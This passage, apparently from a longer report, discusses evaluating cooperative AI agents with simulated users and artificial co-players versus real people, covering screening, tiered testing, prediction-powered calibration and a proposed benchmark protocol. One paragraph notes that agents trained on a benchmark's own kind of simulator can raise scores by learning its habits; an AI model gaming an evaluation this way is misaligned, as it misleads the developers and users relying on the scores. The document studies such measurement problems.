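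Language models that stand in for human co-players need to match how individual people behave, not just their average level of cooperation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared people and models in repeated dilemmas on networks, and found that a group of models can resemble a human group overall while its members behave differently from individual people. For example, a group in which half the players always cooperate and half never do has the same average as a group in which everyone cooperates at random half the time. Learning whom to trust would help an agent in the first group but not in the second.

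*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. It concluded that the simulators failed to reproduce the loss of interest in the specific customers who really did lose interest, rather than being too nice in general. Making all simulated users a little ruder therefore wouldn't solve the problem. In a shared orchard, the equivalent would be failing to predict which players will give up and leave after being treated badly.

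### What simulators are good for

Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators had more than 5,000 conversations with the agent, while people had 495. A developer can repeat a test of that size for every new version of an agent, with the same simulated customers and goals. If the new version does worse with several simulators, the developer has good reason to look for a fault before involving any people. Simulators also let researchers change one thing at a time, such as whether the agent believes its partner is human.

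Simulated users are also useful for stress tests, which don't need to match how common each behavior is among real people. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who lose their temper, wander off the subject or ask for services the agent can't provide. If an agent breaks company policy whenever a customer gets angry, that is worth fixing whether 1% or 20% of real customers get angry. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a real angry customer may do something the simulator doesn't.

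It is less clear whether simulators rank agents in the same order as people do. Seshadri et al. and Zhou et al. each tested only one agent with people, so their results can't be used to compare rankings. If simulators raised every agent's score equally, the ranking would stay the same. But a simulator that provides the order number unprompted hides the difference between agents that know when to ask for it and agents that don't. For example, an agent that asks good questions might succeed 75% of the time with both simulators and people, while one that guesses might succeed 80% of the time with simulators and 60% with people.

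If a benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user that an agent trained with, the agent can raise its score by learning the simulator's habits, just as a self-play agent learns the habits of its own copy. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), developers who train assistants with simulated users commonly use role-playing language models, which tend to be predictable and cooperative.

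## Protocols that combine artificial and human co-players

A hybrid protocol uses artificial co-players for most of the testing and people for the rest. There are three main ways to decide what people will test. In screening, agents' scores with artificial co-players determine which agents people will test. In tiered evaluation, people test an agent only once it reaches a certain stage of development. In calibration, people play a random sample of every agent's sessions, and the organisers use the results to correct the scores the agent earned with artificial co-players.

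### Screening

Screening takes three steps.

1. Every agent plays many sessions with artificial partners.
2. The organisers rank the agents and keep the best few.
3. People play with these finalists, and the human results decide the winner.

Strouse and colleagues similarly used held-out agents as a "cheap proxy" to choose which of their own agents to test with people. Taking five of 23 entries to the final would cut human testing by 78%.

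The danger is that screening discards the agents people would do best with. Suppose five agents would earn these scores, and the organisers keep the top two from the first column:

| Agent | With artificial partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 95 |
| B | 170 | 110 |
| C | 160 | 90 |
| D | 140 | 130 |
| E | 90 | 60 |

People play with A and B, and B wins with 110. Nobody finds out that D would have scored 130. Testing with more people in the final would only make the organisers more certain that B is better than A.

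Biswas and colleagues tested four Overcooked agents. In the Counter Circuit layout, using the human proxy to pick two finalists would have eliminated COLE, the agent that did best with people.

The organisers could keep four agents, which would keep D in the final but cut the human testing by only 20%. They could also screen with several kinds of partner and keep the best agent with each kind, so that an agent suited to beginners isn't eliminated for doing badly with experts. A third option is to give one place in the final to a randomly chosen rejected agent. In the example, D would get that place a third of the time. This would also show how often screening goes wrong, but only after many contests. Even if the rejected agent won none of the first ten, its chance of winning could still be about one in four.

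Screening also depends on the artificial partners treating all agents alike. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing quality checks would detect unequal treatment. Their simulated users re-enacted real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like web apps and games. The researchers gave the simulators ten faults, such as approving broken work, stopping too early or being more lenient with one particular agent. Three published sets of checks each detected five or six of the ten. None detected the leniency towards one agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

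The researchers planted this fault themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common favouritism is. Their checks caught all ten faults, but one check requires a reference ranking of agents to compare with the simulator's ranking. Agreement with the reference ranking matters more for screening than resemblance to real users, and of the six simulators they compared, the one that agreed best was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

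### Tiers

Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of evaluation. At the first, the AI works alone on standard benchmarks, which checks basic ability quickly and cheaply. At the second, it works with surrogates for people while its developers try different designs. The third uses real participants and is slower and more expensive, but Kulveit and colleagues consider it "necessary for full validity". They reserve it for systems approaching deployment and for new domains, where researchers need to establish how well people and AI perform together.

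For an Overcooked agent, the first level might test whether it can make soup alone, and the second how well it plays with clones of itself and other artificial partners. People would play with the agent before it went into a product, or if researchers introduced a new game, because nobody would yet know how human–agent teams perform in that game.

Under this scheme, a mediocre agent still gets a human test if its developer plans to release it, whereas screening would drop it. The savings come from skipping human tests on intermediate versions. A developer that builds 50 versions and releases two would run two human tests.

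The first level can still remove good partners if the pass mark is high. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the human–AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict what a complex model will do. A pass mark low enough to remove only agents that can't do the task at all would avoid most of this problem.

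Timing is a bigger weakness. If people first meet an agent shortly before its release, they may discover a problem that would have been easier to fix a year earlier, and by then the developer has a strong incentive to release the agent anyway. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest starting with simpler human tests and saving the complex ones for promising systems. Even ten people playing for 15 minutes might reveal that an agent keeps blocking a corridor, although ten people are too few to compare two good agents.

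"Approaching deployment" is also a poor trigger for academic research. Most Overcooked agents will never be part of a product, so a paper could claim that its agent coordinates well with people without the agent ever reaching the third level. For such papers, the trigger has to be the claim that the agent coordinates well with people.

### Calibration

Calibration uses people to measure how wrong the proxy is. The statistical method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which adapts older methods from survey sampling. It is for researchers with a few careful measurements and many easily produced predictions. In one example, astronomers want to know what fraction of galaxies are spirals. People classify some of the images, and a program classifies more than a million. The researchers use the images classified by both to estimate the program's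 error, then correct its overall figure.

In a benchmark, a session with a person is the careful measurement, and a session with the proxy is the prediction.

1. The organisers draw a large number of sessions at random. Each has its own scenario, starting positions and random seed.
2. The agent plays all of them with the proxy.
3. The organisers pick a few of these sessions at random, and people play them with the same agent, taking the proxy's place.
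4. The organisers calculate the average difference between the human and proxy scores in these matched sessions, and add it to the proxy's average over the remaining sessions.

With N sessions that only the proxy plays and n matched sessions, the estimate of the agent's average score with people is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here f is the score with the proxy and Y is the score with a person. Suppose an agent averages 150 points over 10,000 sessions with the proxy. In 50 matched sessions, it averages 145 with the proxy and 110 with people, a difference of −35. The estimate is 150 − 35 = 115. This is higher than the human average of 110 because the agent's proxy score was 5 points lower in the matched sessions than overall, which suggests those sessions were slightly harder than average.

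The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(s²/n + s_f²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the human-minus-proxy differences and s_f is that of the proxy scores. If s is 30 and s_f is 40, the margin is about 8 points. If the human scores also have a standard deviation of 40, the 50 human sessions alone would give a margin of 11.

Unlike screening, this method can be right on average even with a poor proxy. If the proxy's scores are 35 points too high, the matched sessions reveal the error. But those sessions have to be a random sample of the sessions the score is meant to cover, and Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution. If people play only the easy scenarios, the correction may be wrong for the hard ones.

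### How much calibration saves

A bad proxy can still make the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the proxy a weight, λ:

(1/n) Σ Yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ fᵢ]

This is the original estimate when λ = 1 and the human average alone when λ = 0. In the example, λ = 0.72 gives 110 + 0.72 × (150 − 145) = 113.6.

The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between human and proxy scores in matched sessions. With that weight and unlimited proxy sessions, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the human sessions alone. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) use this result to plan studies in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, where the number of human measurements needed falls by about the same factor. The last column below uses the original method and assumes that human and proxy scores have equal variance.

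| Correlation ρ | Variance left, best weight | 100 human sessions do the work of | The same, with λ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 101 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 | 500 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles the value of each human session, but one with a correlation of 0.3 adds only a tenth. Without the weight, using the weaker proxy would waste more than a quarter of the human data.

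The organisers have to estimate the best weight from the same small human sample, which adds some noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that in small samples the weighted method can do worse than using the human data alone, although *PPI++* describes the method as "essentially never worse". For normally distributed scores, it always does worse when the correlation is zero. When there is some correlation, it helps only above a minimum sample size.

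### Why the correlation has to come from matched sessions

A proxy can match the average human result without reducing the need for human data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied "digital twins", language models that predict a particular person's answers from that person's earlier ones. It used more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans and examined 12 comparisons from behavioural experiments. In one, which tested whether the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the standardised effect was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for their twins. But after the researchers adjusted for the average effect of the wording, the correlation between people's responses and those of their own twins was 0.003.

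The median correlation across the comparisons was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would give 100 people the precision of about 107, but in that comparison the twins' data showed the effect in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also calculate how high the correlation must be for twins to replace some of the participants. It must be above 0.5 for 75 people to give the precision of 100, and above 0.71 for 50 people to do so.

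Mixing scenarios can make the correlation between proxy and human scores misleadingly high. Suppose people average 20 points in a hard scenario and 80 in an easy one, while the proxy averages 30 and 90. Within each scenario, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated. If half the sessions come from each scenario, the overall correlation is 0.9, which seems to make 100 human sessions as informative as 526. But if the organisers have already decided to run 50 human sessions in each scenario, the proxy adds nothing, because its usefulness then depends on the correlation within each scenario, which is zero. The overall correlation reflects only the difference in difficulty between the scenarios, which the design already takes into account.

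Calibration has been tested in robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up toy kitchen items, and paired each real trial with a simulated one that used a 3D model of the same object in the same position. For one control program, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. At that correlation, the formula allows a reduction of up to 52%. The difference is probably due in large part to the researchers' use of an unweighted estimate and cautious confidence intervals that hold for any sample size.

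For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the researchers left out one of its four starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot had done worse from that position in both reality and simulation, so that one position probably accounted for most of the 0.59 correlation.

Correlations may be lower than these in cooperative games, because people vary more than objects such as toy vegetables. In Overcooked, the kitchen and starting positions are usually fixed, so sessions differ mainly in who is playing, and a single proxy can't predict which participants are skilled. Organisers could use several proxies and a practice round to match each person with a proxy of similar skill. Hanabi is more promising because the cards change from game to game, and a bad deal lowers scores for both people and proxies.

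Organisers can also reduce noise in the proxy's results. For each real trial, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated ones with slightly different starting positions. A benchmark could have the proxy play each matched session 20 times and average the results, at almost no extra expense.

If organisers compare two agents by having each person play with both, the saving depends on how well the proxy predicts the *difference* between the agents' scores, as Chen and colleagues show for paired designs. A Hanabi proxy might correctly predict that both agents will score badly with a certain deal, but that prediction cancels out when the organisers subtract one score from the other. The proxy would help with the comparison only if it could also predict which deals suit which agent.

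### New agents and old calibrations

A proxy's error, measured with one agent, may not be the right correction for later agents. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent's success rate was 14.2 points higher with the easiest simulator than with people. Subtracting 14.2 points from the next agent's score with that simulator would assume that the simulator inflates both agents' scores by the same amount.

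But the error depends on both the agent and the proxy. In the earlier example, the score of the agent that asks good questions needs no correction, while the guesser's score should drop by 20 points. Subtracting 14.2 points from both simulator scores would lower them from 75% and 80% to 60.8% and 65.8%, leaving the guesser ahead when the other agent is really 15 points better.

Badithela and colleagues warn that the difference between simulation and reality varies with the program under test. Wang and colleagues note that applying a correction from one population of people to another requires assuming that the model's errors are the same in both. Every new agent therefore needs some human sessions of its own. When planning those sessions, researchers can still use old results to estimate how large the correlation might be and how many people to recruit.

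### One design for a Melting Pot-style suite

Suppose a suite has 40 mixed-motive scenarios and receives 23 entries. The following protocol combines screening and calibration, and the numbers are illustrative.

Every entry plays all 40 scenarios with bots. The organisers record the focal return and, for each type of bot, the background return. They pick five finalists, at least one of them for its background returns, and add one of the other 18 entries at random.

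People play eight of the 40 scenarios. The organisers choose six in which the agents could shut out or harm an outsider, and in which the outsider could retaliate, bargain or leave. A shared orchard or a territory game would qualify. The organisers draw the other two at random from the remaining 34, in case people cause problems in scenarios where nobody expected them. The human results apply only to these eight scenarios and can't be used to correct the scores for the other 32.

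In each game, one person replaces one bot and the other players are programs. This design avoids the waiting and dropouts of live groups, and each session counts as a separate observation. However, it can't show what happens when several people cooperate against the agents. The organisers could test this by adding a scenario with three human players and running it with 32 groups (96 people).

Each person plays one scenario twice, once with a finalist and once with a reference agent that stays the same from year to year, in random order. With 32 people per scenario, the organisers can detect a difference of about half a standard deviation in each scenario. With all 256 people, they can detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations in the average across scenarios. If each session lasts half an hour, pay and fees cost a university about $2,050 per finalist, or $12,300 for all six. Testing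 all 23 entries this way would cost about $47,000.

**Calibrating.** A human proxy takes the person's place in the same sessions and in thousands of additional ones. If its predictions of the differences between the two agents have a correlation of 0.5 with the human results within scenarios, the 256 people give an estimate as precise as about 341 would without the proxy. If the correlation is close to zero, the proxy adds almost no precision. The organisers should decide before the test whether the proxy-corrected or the human-only estimate will count, so that nobody can pick the more flattering one.

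The organisers publish results with bots separately from results with people. The table below shows how a finalist might compare with the reference agent in the eight scenarios, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. "Human return" is the people's average reward, the counterpart of the background return.

| Measure | Reference agent | Finalist | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
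| Focal return with bots | 20.0 | 26.0 | +6.0 ± 0.1 |
| Focal return with people | 18.0 | 21.0 | +3.0 ± 1.2 |
| Human return | 15.0 | 9.0 | −6.0 ± 1.2 |
| Share of people who would rather play again with this agent | 71% | 29% | −42 points ± 11 |

This finalist beats the reference agent on the usual score, even when people are in the game. But the people playing with it lose 6 points each, and most would prefer the reference agent. Its developers could accurately claim that it earns more in groups of people and artificial agents, but not that it cooperates better with people.

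The organisers should also publish the results for each scenario, because an average can hide a scenario in which people do terribly. With eight separate comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, so a surprising result in a single scenario should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

A result from testing with people applies only to the agent they played with. Developers need a new test to make the same claim after retraining the agent or replacing its language model, or to extend the claim to new scenarios or a different group of users, such as children.

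For minor updates, the organisers could run a smaller check with 64 people, eight per scenario. This check would usually detect a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations in the agent's lead over the reference agent. If it finds such a shift, the developers repeat the full test. A new proxy requires new proxy sessions, but the human results remain valid, and the organisers can reuse them if they saved the starting positions and random seeds.

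### A requirement for everyone or only for claims about people

Organisers could require a protocol like this for every entry (the publication rule described earlier) or only for developers who want to make claims about people (the claims rule).

A universal requirement would produce human scores for bad agents as well as good ones, which researchers need to find out whether a proxy ranks agents correctly. Under a claims rule, developers who expect a poor result will tend not to run the test, so the available human scores would come mostly from agents that do well with people. Kulveit and colleagues lean towards broader reporting, asking developers to publish results for human–AI teams alongside solo benchmarks whenever they release a model.

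The best objection to requiring human tests in every paper is that, because participants are limited, each study would have too few. Suppose a field can recruit 2,000 participants a year and publishes 100 papers on cooperative agents. If every paper needs a human test, each gets 20 people, which is too few to reliably detect even a difference of half a standard deviation. Many of those people would be testing unfinished algorithms, or agents that will only interact with other programs. If only papers that make claims about people need a test, and there are eight of them, each can have 250 participants, enough to detect a much smaller difference.

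The random place in the final provides some of the benefit of a universal rule at a much lower cost. Each year, it adds a score with human co-players for an agent that screening rejected, and after several years researchers could use these scores to check the proxies.

The best objection to a rule that requires human testing only for claims about people is that developers can avoid the test by making no such claims. A company could publish its agent's score of 26.0 with bots, call the product a "teammate" and let customers draw their own conclusions. Without an explicit claim, it wouldn't have to provide evidence. Companies whose agents work poorly with people would have the most reason to do this, while a more careful competitor that ran the test and reported a mixed result might look worse.

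Benchmark organisers could add a leaderboard column for human results and print "not tested with people" wherever an entry has none. They could also require developers who enter an agent as a "teammate" or describe its results as "human–AI coordination" to provide human results or change the wording, since both terms imply that the agent works with people.

A developer might also run the test, dislike the result and make no claim. Registration would make that harder, and the Hanabi challenge by Dizdarević and colleagues already requires it. Organisers of human tests could also require registration and list every registered test, including those with unpublished results.

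None of this affects a company that stays off the leaderboard and sells its agent directly. The deployment rule would cover that company however it advertises the agent, but benchmark organisers can't enforce the rule. Customers could enforce it by refusing to buy untested agents, and regulators could by law.
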